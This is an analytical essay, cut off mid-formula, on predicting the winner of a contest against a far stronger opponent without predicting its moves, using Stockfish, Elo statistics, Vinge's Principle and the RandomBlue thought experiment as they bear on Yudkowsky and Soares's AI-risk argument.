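# Predicting who wins against a far stronger opponent without predicting the moves

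## The claim and the terms it needs

An outcome forecast is a probability for how a contest ends. People can sometimes make a good one with almost no idea what either side will do. Chess is the standard example. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about the dangers of advanced AI, use it in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Stockfish 17 is a program that plays chess much better than any human. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that someone playing against it could easily predict that Stockfish would win, but could not predict its moves, because that would take a player at least as good as Stockfish 17.

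Read strictly, the part about moves is a little too strong. If the amateur captures Stockfish's queen and Stockfish can capture a queen in return, even a beginner will guess the next move. But the amateur can be nearly certain of losing without being able to predict the whole sequence of Stockfish's moves. If the amateur guesses each move correctly half the time, and the guesses are independent, the chance of getting forty in a row right is about one in a trillion.

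In the Stockfish case, we can predict the result far better than the individual moves. This seems odd because the moves determine the result under the rules of chess. Vingean uncertainty is this combination of less certainty about a more capable agent's actions and more certainty about their result. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to hold for AI systems that act in the wider world.

### Contests and forecasts

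The example uses several ideas that are easy to blur together.

- A *contest* is a situation in which two parties want outcomes that cannot both happen, and each acts to bring about its own. Two companies bidding for a single broadcasting licence are in one.
- An *outcome forecast* gives a probability for how the contest ends without predicting the individual actions: "Stockfish has a 99 percent chance of winning this game."
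- A *move forecast* gives a probability for the next action of one party: "There is a 30 percent chance that Stockfish castles now."
- A *strength gap* is the difference in the two parties' ability to win a given contest under given rules. Stockfish is far stronger than any grandmaster at chess; at poker the gap runs the other way, since Stockfish cannot play poker at all.
- A *fixed contest* is a contest whose goals, tools and rules neither party can change. A tournament chess game is fixed. A war usually isn't.

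Tournament chess is played under unusually fixed conditions, and the people who measure playing strength work to keep them fixed. Under the rating regulations of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, a game counts towards a player's rating only if it follows the federation's laws of chess and gives both sides enough time to think. If either player is rated 2400 or more, for instance, each must have at least 120 minutes for a game of 60 moves. Forfeits do not count, so a player who fails to turn up loses the game but no rating points. Chess ratings therefore measure only how well people do in games actually played under these fixed conditions.

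### The Elo formula

An Elo rating, named after the physicist and chess player Arpad Elo, is a number for playing strength, built so that the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score. The expected score is the average result per game, with a win counted as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Coddy's *Elo calculator* uses the formula in its common form. For the weaker player it reads:

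expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

Here the gap is the stronger player's rating minus the weaker player's. The stronger player's expected score is 1 minus the weaker player's, because the two scores in any game add up to 1.

With no gap, 10^0 is 1, so each player's expected score is 1/2. With a gap of 400 points, the exponent is 1, and the weaker player's expected score is 1/11, or about 0.09. With a gap of 800, the exponent is 2, and the weaker player's expected score is 1/101, or about 0.01. The stronger player's expected score divided by the weaker player's is exactly 10^(gap/400), so each additional 400 points multiplies this ratio by ten. The formula depends only on the gap, so a player at 1200 facing one at 1600 has the same expected score as a player at 2400 facing one at 2800.

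FIDE does its own calculations from a printed table, which differs slightly from the formula once the gap is large.

| Gap in points | Weaker player, by formula | Weaker player, by FIDE table | Stronger player's points for each point of the weaker, by formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 200 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 3.2 |
| 400 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 10 |
| 600 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 32 |
| 800 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 100 |

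The zero in the last row is there because the table rounds the weaker player's expected score to 0 when the gap is above 735 points. ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* gives the example of a grandmaster rated 2650 against an opponent rated 1900. The table puts the grandmaster's expected score at 100 percent, while the formula gives the opponent slightly more than 0.01.

A rating is in effect a forecast that changes when results differ from it. After a game, a player's rating changes by the actual score minus the expected score, multiplied by a factor called K, which is 10 for players who have reached 2400 and 20 or 40 for most others. The grandmaster in this case therefore gains nothing by winning, loses 5 points for a draw and loses 10 for a defeat. Lichess, a chess website, describes the same calculation for a whole tournament, using the total actual and expected scores.

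An expected score differs from a probability of winning because draws count as half a point. A player who expects 0.09 per game should collect 9 points from 100 games, which could come from 9 wins and 91 losses or from 18 draws and 82 losses. The difference matters a good deal at the top of the game. The essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* compares an engine rating of 3700 with the highest rating any human has reached, 2882, and gives theoretical chances of about 100 to 1. It adds that the single point the human could hope for would almost certainly come from two draws. A human with an expected score of 0.01 may therefore never win a game.

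Rating gaps in most serious chess are much smaller than these. Before their 2026 world championship match, the challenger Javokhir Sindarov was rated 2782 and the champion Gukesh Dommaraju 2710, according to Sportal.bg's *Синдаров с рекордна преднина в ранглистата пред световния шампион* (2026). By the formula, that 72-point gap gives Gukesh an expected score of 0.40 points per game, or between 5 and 6 points over the 14 games of the match. This is only a weak forecast of who will win. In 2016 Magnus Carlsen was rated 81 points above Sergey Karjakin, but he fell behind late in the match and needed a tie-break to keep his title. An amateur watching these matches can't predict either player's moves and can't say with much confidence who will win, so being baffled by someone's play doesn't help forecast the result. The Stockfish example differs from a title match in the size of the strength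 gap.

### Chess engines and odds

A chess engine is a program that plays chess by looking ahead through possible moves and replies, scoring the positions it reaches, and picking the move that leads to the best result it can find against good replies. The engine Stockfish scores positions with a compact neural network and gets much of its strength from searching deeply. Pohl (2026), who tests engines on two laptops, measured Stockfish 17 at about 600,000 positions a second on one processor thread, with 26 games running at once.

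Stockfish's best-known rival is Leela Chess Zero (Leela), which uses a much larger neural network and looks at far fewer positions. When Stockfish 16 came out in 2023, its developers named Leela as the challenger in most of the major engine finals. Both programs are free and open source, so anyone who doubts that they would lose to either one can play it and find out.

The chess engine Stockfish 17 is rated between 718 and 834 points above Carlsen, the highest-rated human. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) puts Carlsen at 2804 on the December 2026 list, and Computer Chess Index (2026) gives Stockfish 17 a rating of 3522, 3617 or 3638, depending on how much time the engines have to calculate. By the formula, Carlsen would have an expected score of roughly 0.01 per game against Stockfish.

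Subtracting a human's rating from an engine's is less reliable than it looks. Elo forecasts depend only on the difference between two ratings, so adding 200 points to every engine on a list would not change the forecast for a game between any two of them. Whoever compiles the list therefore has to choose where to anchor it. Engines get their ratings almost entirely by playing other engines, and humans get theirs by playing other humans, so little connects the two scales. Pohl fixes Stockfish 17.1 at 3854 on a list built from 120,000 games between engines. He calls the unit "Celo", for computer Elo, arguing that engine chess has had no human or "realistic" Elo numbers since engines passed human strength. Even a single group of testers can produce very different figures for one program. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives separate lists for two chess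 variants that shuffle the starting position, with Stockfish 18 at 4093 on one and 3829 on the other. He strongly advises readers to consult other lists.

The uncertainty about scales does surprisingly little harm to the forecast, because a forecaster can be quite wrong about the size of a very large rating gap and still be right about who wins, provided that the formula holds for such gaps. Carlsen's expected score is about 0.016 per game with the lowest of the Computer Chess Index figures, and about 0.002 with Pohl's number taken at face value, which widens the gap to 1,050 points. The two estimates of the gap differ by more than 300 points, but the expected scores differ by only about one and a half points in a hundred games. The same 300-point error would matter much more for two players whom everyone thought equal, since the weaker player's expected score would be 0.15 instead of 0.50.

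The gap is even larger for an ordinary player. FIDE publishes no rating below 1400, and a player rated exactly 1400 is more than 2,100 points below Stockfish 17 on the lowest of the three figures. The formula predicts that this player would score about one point in 200,000 games, which is too many to test in practice.

Stockfish 17, the engine in the example, dates from September 2024 and is no longer the strongest version. In tests by the Stockfish developers, version 18, released in January 2026, was up to 46 Elo points stronger and won four times as many game pairs as it lost. (A game pair is two games from the same opening, with the engines swapping colours.) Computer Chess Index shows a smaller improvement of 10 to 31 points. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) dates version 19 to 5 September 2026, and the Stockfish developers report that it gained up to 44 more points.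 Stockfish 17 would now be expected to lose a match to either successor, but a human opponent would not notice the difference between them.

Even games between a top engine and a human are so one-sided that people who want a close game arrange a handicap. Playing at odds means that the stronger player starts without some of its pieces. It lacks one pawn at pawn odds, a knight at knight odds and the queen at queen odds, and the rest of the game is unchanged. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* mentions one such game from November 2020, in which the engine Komodo beat Nakamura, one of the world's best players, despite being two pawns down. These odds are unrelated to betting odds, which are a ratio of probabilities.

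Players can also handicap the stronger side by giving it less time, which is called time odds. In 2020 the Stockfish developers estimated that version 11, on an ordinary four-core computer, could play evenly with the human champion while using a thousandth of the champion's thinking time. This estimate did not come from a match, but it describes the strength gap in terms that people unfamiliar with chess ratings can understand.

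### Three separate questions

The claim "We cannot predict its moves, but we can predict that it wins" raises three questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

The amateur cannot work out the game in advance, so confidence in the forecast must come from something other than calculating the moves. Explaining that confidence is a problem of reasoning under uncertainty, and the problem would arise even if nobody had invented ratings.

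Only results can show whether a confident forecast is reliable. If a forecaster gives the stronger player an expected score of 0.99 in each of many games, that player should score about 99 points per hundred games. The Elo formula gives an expected score for every rating gap, and actual games can prove it wrong. Its predictions are hardest to check at extreme gaps, because the weaker side scores so rarely that a few lucky draws can noticeably change the results. Reliability also depends on the conditions of play. A forecast for an even game may be worthless for a game at queen odds, or against someone who has discovered a kind of position that the stronger player handles badly.

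This may not carry over to opponents and settings unlike chess. A chess game has no dice or hidden cards, both players usually have a long record of earlier games, and neither can change what counts as winning. Armies have no rating list, and a weaker army may decide that it only needs to survive. Yudkowsky and Soares also extend the argument beyond chess when they go from Stockfish to AI, and a person could accept everything they say about Stockfish and still doubt that it applies to AI.

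## Why the outcome can be easier to predict than the moves

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into half of this idea, the difficulty of predicting the moves, when he tried to write something close to a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his recollection that the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that writers face this problem whenever they imagine an intelligence greater than their own.

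A novelist can easily write that a brilliant general wins the war. Writing the general's plan is much harder, because the novelist has to come up with a plan good enough to win.

### From Vinge's remark to Vinge's Principle

Arbital, an online reference work that covers AI alignment, describes the general problem as *Vinge's Principle*, under which less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. The example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that won a 1997 rematch against world champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5–2.5, according to *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026). If an amateur could predict every move Deep Blue would make, the amateur could make those moves and play as well as Deep Blue. Since amateurs don't play that well, they can't predict all the moves.

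Vinge's Principle is a claim about what people can work out with the time and tools they have. A reader of the Arbital page objected that anyone could predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its program with pencil and paper, which is true in principle but far too slow. A person checking one position a second without sleeping would need a week to reproduce one second of Stockfish 17's search at the speed Pohl measured. Someone who did have the time could also play the moves they predicted, so the copying argument still holds.

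The principle doesn't tell us who wins. Yudkowsky addressed that question in two blog posts in October 2008. In *Expected Creative Surprises* (October 24), he wrote that he can't predict a superior player's next move but can predict that he himself will lose. In *Belief in Intelligence* (October 25), he asked what it means to believe that Kasparov is better than some lesser grandmaster, whom he called Mr. G. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell the two apart by their moves. To predict what either would play, he would look for the best move he could find, so his guess would be the same for both. His belief that Kasparov is better therefore affects only the probability he gives to Kasparov winning, not the moves he predicts.

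The same post has an example without an opponent. A friend is driving Yudkowsky to the airport through a city Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can't predict whether the car will turn left or right at any junction, but he is confident that it will reach the airport, and he would be just as confident if the friend lived in a different part of town. This is an unusual kind of prediction. Astronomers predict where the planets will be by calculating forwards step by step from where they are now. Some problems have a shortcut, but it can still give the intermediate steps. If a coin starts heads up and turns over once a minute, it will show heads after a hundred minutes, and the same rule tells us which side is up at every minute in between. Yudkowsky needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city, which lets him predict the destination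 but none of the turns.

One commenter thought this was unremarkable, because every control system works the same way. If a thermostat is set to 20°C, we can predict the temperature of a room months ahead, but not when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The commenter gave a good explanation: the driver or the thermostat selects the actions to produce the result, so the result isn't just a consequence of the actions. When circumstances change, the actions change to keep the result the same.

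The thermostat also shows that this kind of prediction doesn't require a clever agent. We can't predict when it will switch because we don't know the weather, and the passenger can't predict the turns because he has no map. An amateur playing Stockfish can see the whole board and knows the rules, but still can't predict the moves because he can't work out what follows from the position.

### RandomBlue

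Arbital uses a thought experiment to isolate this missing ability. It goes as follows.

1. An amateur plays against Deep Blue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, the amateur gives a probability to every legal move.
2. These probabilities are well calibrated, which means that Deep Blue plays the moves with a 5 percent forecast about 5 percent of the time. This is easy to achieve. If there are 20 legal moves, giving each of them 5 percent is enough.
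3. The amateur then plays a second opponent, RandomBlue. On every turn RandomBlue draws its move at random, using the probabilities that the amateur would give for Deep Blue in that position.
4. The amateur's move forecasts for the two opponents are therefore identical on every turn.
5. The amateur still expects to lose to Deep Blue, and expects to do much better against RandomBlue.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a position has only two sensible moves. One wins and the other loses, but the amateur can't tell which is which, so he gives each a 50 percent chance of being played, whether the player is Deep Blue or RandomBlue. Deep Blue's search finds the winning move, so it is certain to play it, while RandomBlue has only an even chance of doing so. After ten positions like this, RandomBlue has less than one chance in a thousand of having avoided a mistake.

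The two opponents' moves look equally random to the amateur. Deep Blue's moves depend on facts about the position that the amateur doesn't know, while RandomBlue's depend only on the amateur's opinion.

If the amateur gives both opponents the same probabilities on every turn, it seems that the chance of winning should also be the same. For a reasoner with unlimited computing power, it would be:

P(opponent wins) = the sum of P(g) over every game g that the opponent wins

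Here P(g) is the probability of one complete sequence of moves, found by multiplying the forecasts for each turn. If the amateur chooses moves in the same way against both opponents, the sums are the same for Deep Blue and RandomBlue, because the forecasts are the same. Anyone who could do this calculation would contradict themselves by expecting to lose to one and beat the other, so they would have to change their move forecasts. In the simplified position, they would work out that A wins and give it 100 percent, and RandomBlue would then play A every time, just like Deep Blue.

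The amateur can't carry out the calculation because there are far too many possible games. The outcome forecast has to come from somewhere else, such as Deep Blue's past results, and the amateur has no way to check it against all the move forecasts. In a footnote to the Stockfish example, *If Anyone Builds It* similarly notes that the rules of chess settle which games are possible and how they end, but no human knows all these facts, and neither does Stockfish. Both lack what philosophers call logical omniscience, the ability to know everything that follows from what one already knows.

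*Expected Creative Surprises* has an earlier version of the experiment, in which the opponent is Kasparov and a computer picks moves at random, using the probabilities Yudkowsky assigns to Kasparov's moves. Yudkowsky expected this randomized player to make dreadful moves now and then, such as opening by pushing the pawn in front of the king's knight two squares. Several readers objected that if he is sure Kasparov would never open like that, he should give the move a probability of zero, and the computer would never play it.

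The readers are right about obviously bad moves, but a weak player can't give zero probability to every bad move, because many look just as good as the good ones. The risk of a mistake also adds up over a game. If the amateur puts a total of 5 percent on losing moves in each position, RandomBlue has only about a 13 percent chance of getting through 40 moves without playing one.

RandomBlue's strength depends on whose guesses it uses. One reader imagined a version that draws from Kasparov's own probabilities for what he would play, and thought it would crush any amateur. Another thought Kasparov would still beat it by exploiting its occasional mistakes. Someone who had solved chess would give every mistake zero probability, so their RandomBlue would play perfectly. The difference in strength between Deep Blue and RandomBlue therefore roughly measures how much the forecaster doesn't know about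 chess.

### Why a surprising move can be good or bad news

Suppose that Deep Blue gives up a knight for no reason the amateur can see. The amateur had thought this very unlikely. Deep Blue plays whichever move its search scores highest, so the sacrifice must have scored higher than all the alternatives, perhaps thirty of them. It's more likely that the sacrifice is better than it looked than that all the alternatives were worse than they looked, so the amateur should now expect to lose sooner.

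If RandomBlue makes the same sacrifice in the same position, the amateur should be pleased to be a knight up. RandomBlue drew the move from a list of the amateur's own guesses, so the draw gives the amateur no reason to think the sacrifice is better than it looked.

This only works if the amateur knows which opponent is playing. Suppose an anonymous opponent is equally likely to be a strong engine or a program that picks at random from 30 legal moves. It makes a strange move that the engine would play once in 100 such positions and the random program once in 30. The chance that the opponent is the random program rises from 50 percent to about 77 percent, so the amateur is more likely to win than it seemed before the move.

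A strong player's surprising moves can also be mistakes, so a strange move isn't always a sign of deep calculation. Yudkowsky (2016) wrote *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* when AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, had won the first two games of its match against a top professional and was winning the third. He wrote that its games seemed to look even to human players until the machine won. This fits his argument, since a human who can't see why the machine is ahead will think the position is level. AlphaGo then lost the fourth game. Yudkowsky added a note that the way it lost at least partly invalidated his post, and that it might be several years before anyone knew what truly superhuman Go looked like.

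### Four conditions for the forecast

The argument that the stronger side will win relies on four premises:

1. The opponent steers towards a result that the forecaster knows.
2. The opponent is better at this than the side trying to stop it.
3. The contest leaves room for better play than that side's own.
4. The opponent can still reach the result from where the contest stands.

An amateur's game against Stockfish from the normal starting position meets all four, but each of them can fail.

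We can know an opponent's goal without knowing whether the opponent will achieve it. Deep Blue's programmers built its search to find winning moves, so they knew its goal before the 1996 match against Kasparov, but it lost. It won the rematch by only one point. An amateur could be far more confident of losing to Deep Blue than Kasparov could, but only because the amateur is a much weaker player than Kasparov. A forecast needs evidence about both sides, and the best evidence is usually their past results.

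Tic-tac-toe is small enough for an ordinary person to learn a perfect strategy, and even a superhuman opponent can do no better than draw against someone who follows it. Arbital notes that Vingean uncertainty may break down in a domain that is extremely simple and sufficiently closed, because we may already know the best play. We can still easily predict a draw, but we do so from our knowledge of the game rather than the opponent's strength. Even so, we may not be able to predict the moves, because the first player can open in a corner, in the centre or at an edge. All of these lead to a draw with good play, so we can't infer the choice from the opponent's skill.

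Even in a solved game, a stronger player can win if the opponent can't play perfectly. Computers have solved checkers, which is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, but nearly all humans would still lose to a program that uses the solution.

The result must also be reachable. If Stockfish has only a king against an amateur's king and queen, it can't win, because a lone king can't deliver checkmate. The best it can get is a draw, and only if the amateur blunders. That case is easy to judge, but in most contests nobody can say for certain whether a win is still possible against the best defence, so the forecaster has to estimate this from similar situations.

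If we don't know the opponent's goal, knowing its skill helps us much less in predicting the outcome. Suppose the passenger doesn't know whether the friend is driving to the airport or to a surprise party. Learning that the friend is a superb driver should make the passenger more confident that the car will get to wherever the friend is going, but no more confident of catching the flight.

Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine whose goal is unknown. From its metal pipes and superconducting cables, we could work out that something very intelligent had designed it to move energy around efficiently, without knowing what the energy was for. Many different goals require energy, so we might predict that the machine will keep collecting it, even though we couldn't predict the final result. Agents with different final goals have reason to take some of the same intermediate steps, a tendency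 Arbital calls instrumental convergence. We can also look at the results of an agent's past actions. If they were all of the same kind, that kind of result may be its goal, and we can expect its future actions to produce more of it.

Predicting the outcome of a contest can take less knowledge than predicting the moves. If one party's goal rules out the other's, we can predict that the weaker party won't get what it wants, even without knowing what the stronger party will do. But we first have to know that the goals conflict, which is difficult when we don't know one of them.

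### Do chess programs have goals?

*Chess bots do not have goals* criticizes *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. The post objects that a chess program isn't trying to win. After training, it gets no reward for winning. It doesn't look for more games to win, set traps for weak opponents, or protest if someone makes an illegal move. If the objection is right, the first of the four premises seems to fail in the example that made the argument famous.

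A MIRI employee who had worked on the essay replied in the comments that the chess example was only meant to show that a machine can outperform humans at a cognitive task and pursue a single goal over many turns. He thought chess programs are safe because they can do so few things, whether or not they pursue goals.

The two sides barely disagree about predicting a chess game. The objector accepts that "trying to win" explains a chess program's choices very well as long as we only consider legal chess moves, and that is enough to predict the outcome. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* uses "consequentialism" to mean choosing actions for their expected consequences, and a program can do this on a chessboard without wanting anything in the way a person does. Similarly, we can predict the temperature of a room with a thermostat even though the thermostat doesn't want the room to be warm.

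They disagree about whether the description still applies outside the game. Many goals would produce the same chess moves but very different behaviour elsewhere, and the objector doubts that training on chess would pick out the goal of winning by any available method. Stockfish's results can't settle this, because they all come from inside the game.

### Ice cubes, beliefs and share prices

People often predict results confidently without knowing the steps, and most of these predictions don't depend on anyone being clever. For example, nobody can predict the path of a single molecule in an ice cube, but everybody knows the cube will melt in a warm room. The prediction works because the molecules can be arranged in vastly more ways as liquid water than as ice at that temperature, and random jostling is enough to get them there.

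A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* compared this to a pinball that bounces unpredictably but ends up in the hole at the bottom. Another replied that someone who knew the probabilities for every bounce could calculate that the ball would reach the hole. *Belief in Intelligence* says that a probability for each of Kasparov's moves isn't enough to predict the outcome, and that we also need to know he is trying to win.

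RandomBlue gives us a way to tell these cases apart. If we replace each bounce of the pinball with a random draw from our own forecasts, the ball still ends up at the bottom, and the ice would still melt if we did the same to it. If we replace Deep Blue's moves this way, the expected result changes completely. We can also test the cases by adding an obstacle. When a road is closed, a driver takes another one to the same destination, whereas a pinball whose hole is blocked stops somewhere else. The pinball also won't roll uphill to reach a better way down, but a chess player will give up a queen to force checkmate later.

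The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* is closer to Yudkowsky's idea. This means treating something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will act like one. In his 1971 paper "Intentional Systems", Dennett suggested that a person's best hope of beating a good chess computer is to work out the most rational move and expect the computer to play it.

That is a method for forecasting moves, and it works only as well as the forecaster can find rational moves. Yudkowsky used it when he guessed the best move for Kasparov and for Mr. G and got the same answer for both. The two ideas overlap, because anyone who says Stockfish is steering towards a win has already taken the intentional stance. But a hopeless beginner is trying to win too, so to predict the result we also have to compare how good the two sides are.

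Financial markets look like another case of losing to something cleverer. An investor who has no idea whether a share will rise or fall tomorrow can still expect not to beat the market. The reasoning resembles the argument behind Vinge's Principle. If public information made tomorrow's rise easy to predict, other traders would buy today, and the price would already have gone up. Professional fund managers' results suggest that beating the market is hard. Ganti, Flaherty and Didio (2026), in *SPIVA® U.S. Mid-Year 2026*, report that 67 percent of actively managed funds investing in large US companies did worse than the S&P 500 index in the first half of 2026. In 2025 the figure was 79 percent. Ganti (2026), in *Measuring the Managers*, counts only three years out of 25 in which a majority of these funds beat the index.

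But the market isn't an opponent that steers towards a result. When the investment consultant Charles Ellis wrote in the 1970s that the market was beating the managers, professional investors already did much of the trading, so the managers were largely competing with each other. They can't all beat their own average, and their fees bring them below it. And unlike a chess player who does worse than Stockfish in a game, an investor who does worse than the market hasn't necessarily lost anything. The S&P 500 rose 10 percent in the first half of 2026, so a fund could trail it and still make its clients money.

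The market forecast is also much weaker than the one for Stockfish, and it varies with the kind of fund. Ganti and colleagues found that only 38 percent of emerging-market funds trailed their benchmark over those six months, while 77 percent of general government bond funds did. The forecast gets stronger over long periods. Swedroe reports in *Active Management's Persistent Failure* that 95 percent of US domestic equity funds did worse than a broad US index over the 20 years to 2025. That figure is high partly because S&P counts funds that closed or merged as having underperformed, as Ganti explains. Among funds holding a broad mix of large companies, these account for most of the failures over 20 years.

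Past results are our best evidence about chess players, but they are a poor guide to funds. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* tracked large-company funds that had been in the top half of their group, and only 4.5 percent of them stayed there in each of the next four years. If the rankings had been random each year, about 6 percent would have stayed.

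## From a gap in strength to a probability of winning

Past results predict future results much better for chess players than for investment funds. In millions of recorded games, favourites usually win, but they score slightly less well than their ratings predict.

### Do favourites score what Elo predicts?

In *The Elo rating system* (2011), the chess statistician Jeff Sonas used records that FIDE gave him to compare expected and actual scores in 1.54 million games, nearly every game that FIDE used for ratings between October 2007 and August 2010. Players with a 240-point advantage scored about 76 percent instead of the expected 80, and players with a 180-point advantage scored about 70 percent instead of 73. The Elo formula gives these lower scores for gaps of 200 and 150 points, so the real difference in strength seemed to be five-sixths of the difference in ratings. When Sonas shrank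 every gap by that factor, the Elo curve fitted the results well, so the curve had the right shape but the ratings were too spread out.

The problem got worse over the next decade. *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (Sonas, 2024) reports that favourites with a 200-point lead were scoring 68 percent instead of the predicted 76. The errors were largest among weaker players. Those rated near 1000 were predicted to score 8 percent against opponents rated near 1400, but they scored 19 percent. Between 1000 and 2000, the real differences in strength were only about 60 percent as large as the ratings implied. Results between masters were closer to the predictions.

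Sonas mainly blames the formula for a player's first rating. Many newcomers, often children, started with ratings below their real strength. They took points from established players, who then became underrated and took points from their next opponents. A blog post reviewing his evidence, *should these quantities be linear* (2023), called his treatment of the pandemic one of two major issues to sort out before FIDE went ahead. The pandemic can't be the whole explanation, since favourites were already scoring less than predicted in 2007.

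FIDE accepted most of his proposals. In March 2024 it raised the ratings of some 350,000 players below 2000 by up to 400 points, as *fide adds rating points to more than 300 000 players* reports. A player at 1000 moved to 1400, while a player at 2000 stayed at 2000. By the formula, the weaker player's expected score against the stronger one rose tenfold, from 0.003 to 0.03, although neither player had changed in strength.

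The right correction also depends on where people play. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026), which analyses Lichess games, replaces the textbook formula with a curve fitted to the site's own results. It does this partly because the same rating gap leads to different scores at different rating levels and speeds of play, and partly because the formula ignores White's advantage. Between players with equal ratings, White averaged 0.515 points per game in blitz (very fast chess) and 0.505 in classical games.

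### Very large gaps

In Sonas's 2011 data, favourites rated 700 to 900 points above their opponents typically scored between 98 and 100 percent. This agrees with the formula, which gives 98 percent at 700 points and 99 at 900, but the data are sparse. Only 53 games had a gap of exactly 700 points, and the favourites scored 52 out of 53 in them, or 98.1 percent.

ChessBase reports a later count by Sonas of 199 games in which players rated 2600 to 2799 played opponents rated below 2000. The favourites scored 192 points, or 96.5 percent, and the weaker players scored the other 7. All the gaps were larger than 600 points, so the formula predicts at most 6 points for the weaker players, and only about 2 if the typical gap was 800. The formula may therefore understate the weaker side's score by a factor of two or three at these gaps, though it still identifies the favourite correctly.

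For years, FIDE's 400-point rule counted any rating gap above 400 points as 400, so the favourite's expected score could never exceed 92 percent. A leading grandmaster therefore gained at least 0.8 rating points for any win, however weak the opponent. According to *FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of ‘Stealing’ Rating Points*, FIDE let players benefit from the rule only once per tournament from January 2022, then restored it in full in March 2024. In 2025 Hikaru Nakamura gained nine points from 11 wins in two American tournaments, against players rated as low as 1800. Weeks later, FIDE abolished the cap for players rated 2650 or above, about 70 grandmasters, so the full gap now counts for them, according to *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'*.

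Neither version of the rule forecasts these games well. The stronger player actually scores 96.5 percent, while the old rule gives 92 percent and the new one gives 100 percent at the largest gaps. Sonas calculates that a grandmaster who scores a typical 12.5 points in 13 such games would gain about 5 rating points under the old rule and lose about 5 under the new one. He thinks a cap at 500 or 600 points would have been more realistic.

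One reader of the 2011 article suspected that the cap had caused the problem Sonas found. If strong players collect rating points from games they are almost sure to win, they become overrated and then score less than predicted against everybody else. On this view, the shortfall comes from how FIDE calculates ratings rather than from chess itself. Testing the idea would require ratings that the cap had never affected.

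Upsets happen even when the gap in strength is enormous. Acher and Esnault (2016), in *Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines*, collected 4.78 million games and picked out three remarkable results.

| Winner's rating | Loser's rating | Gap | Winner's expected score by formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2794 (Viswanathan Anand) | 776 | 0.011 |
| 1833 | 2710 (Sergei Movsesian) | 877 | 0.006 |
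| 1551 | 2573 | 1,022 | 0.003 |

These wins don't refute the formula, because grandmasters who play hundreds of games at a gap of 1,000 points should occasionally lose one. To test the formula, we would need to know how many games at the same gap the favourites won, and Acher and Esnault don't give that number. They don't describe the conditions of play either. A grandmaster who plays thirty amateurs at once in an exhibition will sometimes lose to one of them, which is weak evidence about a normal game. Some games in the database hardly look serious. In one, a player rated 1843 walked his king up the board and was checkmated on move four.

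### Draws make the forecast less simple

The Elo formula doesn't show how much of an expected score comes from draws, which depends on how good the two players are. *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (Milvang, 2024) uses 7.67 million games to estimate separate probabilities for wins, draws and losses. Players drew 22 percent of their games when the average rating of the two was about 1800, and 40 percent when it was 2400. The paper's formula gives the following results for two games with the same 200-point gap, with the stronger player as White.

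| | Stronger player wins | Draw | Weaker player wins | Stronger player's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 against 1700 | 68% | 20% | 12% | 0.78 |
| 2500 against 2300 | 60% | 33% | 7% | 0.76 |

The expected scores are almost the same, but both players are less likely to win the second game.

Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, builds this pattern into a model. Leaving aside the advantage of playing White, the chances of a win, a draw and a loss for a player of strength *a* against a player of strength *b* are in the proportions

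e^a : e^(β₀ + (1 + β₁)(a + b)/2) : e^b

A strength of 0 corresponds to a rating of 1500, and each unit is worth about 174 rating points. The number β₀ sets how common draws are in general. If β₁ is zero, two evenly matched players are equally likely to draw at every level, and if it is positive, stronger pairs draw more. Using 24,888 games from US Open tournaments between 2006 and 2019, Glickman estimated β₀ at −0.47 and β₁ at 0.12. The model fitted clearly better than versions in which β₁ was zero. It gives two players at 1500 a 24 percent chance of a draw, and two players at about 1850 a 28 percent chance. (Glickman's text has 49 percent for the second pair, which doesn't follow from his equation.)

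The equation also implies that a much weaker player's points come mostly from draws. Widening the gap by 400 points while keeping the average rating the same makes the weaker player's wins ten times rarer relative to losses, but draws only about three times rarer. An 1100 player has roughly a 1 percent chance of beating a 1900 player and a 6 percent chance of drawing, so about three-quarters of the weaker player's points should come from draws.

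According to *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (2026), Elo's expected scores are a reasonable approximation in most competitions with draws, but the error in this approximation matters more where draws are very common, as they can be in chess.

The link between ratings and draws can change over time. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, compared games from before March 2020 with games from after August 2021. Players with the same ratings were 4.3 percentage points more likely to draw in the later games. Two players rated 2000 drew about as often as two players rated 2144 had before. The increase also appeared when the same two people met again with the same colours, so it didn't come from a change in who was playing.

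The likely cause is that all players got better. Stockfish 12, the first version with a neural network, came out in September 2020, and players could prepare with it for free. Ben-Moshe and Genesove had no data on who used engines or how, so they can't prove this. If all players improve together, the differences between them stay about the same, and so do their ratings. A rating therefore measures how well someone plays only relative to other players.

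### Decisiveness

A given advantage in strength is worth more in some contests than in others. Decisiveness is how strongly a contest turns an advantage in strength into a higher chance of winning. Economists often describe it with a formula named after Gordon Tullock, who used it to study people who spend money competing for a prize:

p = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

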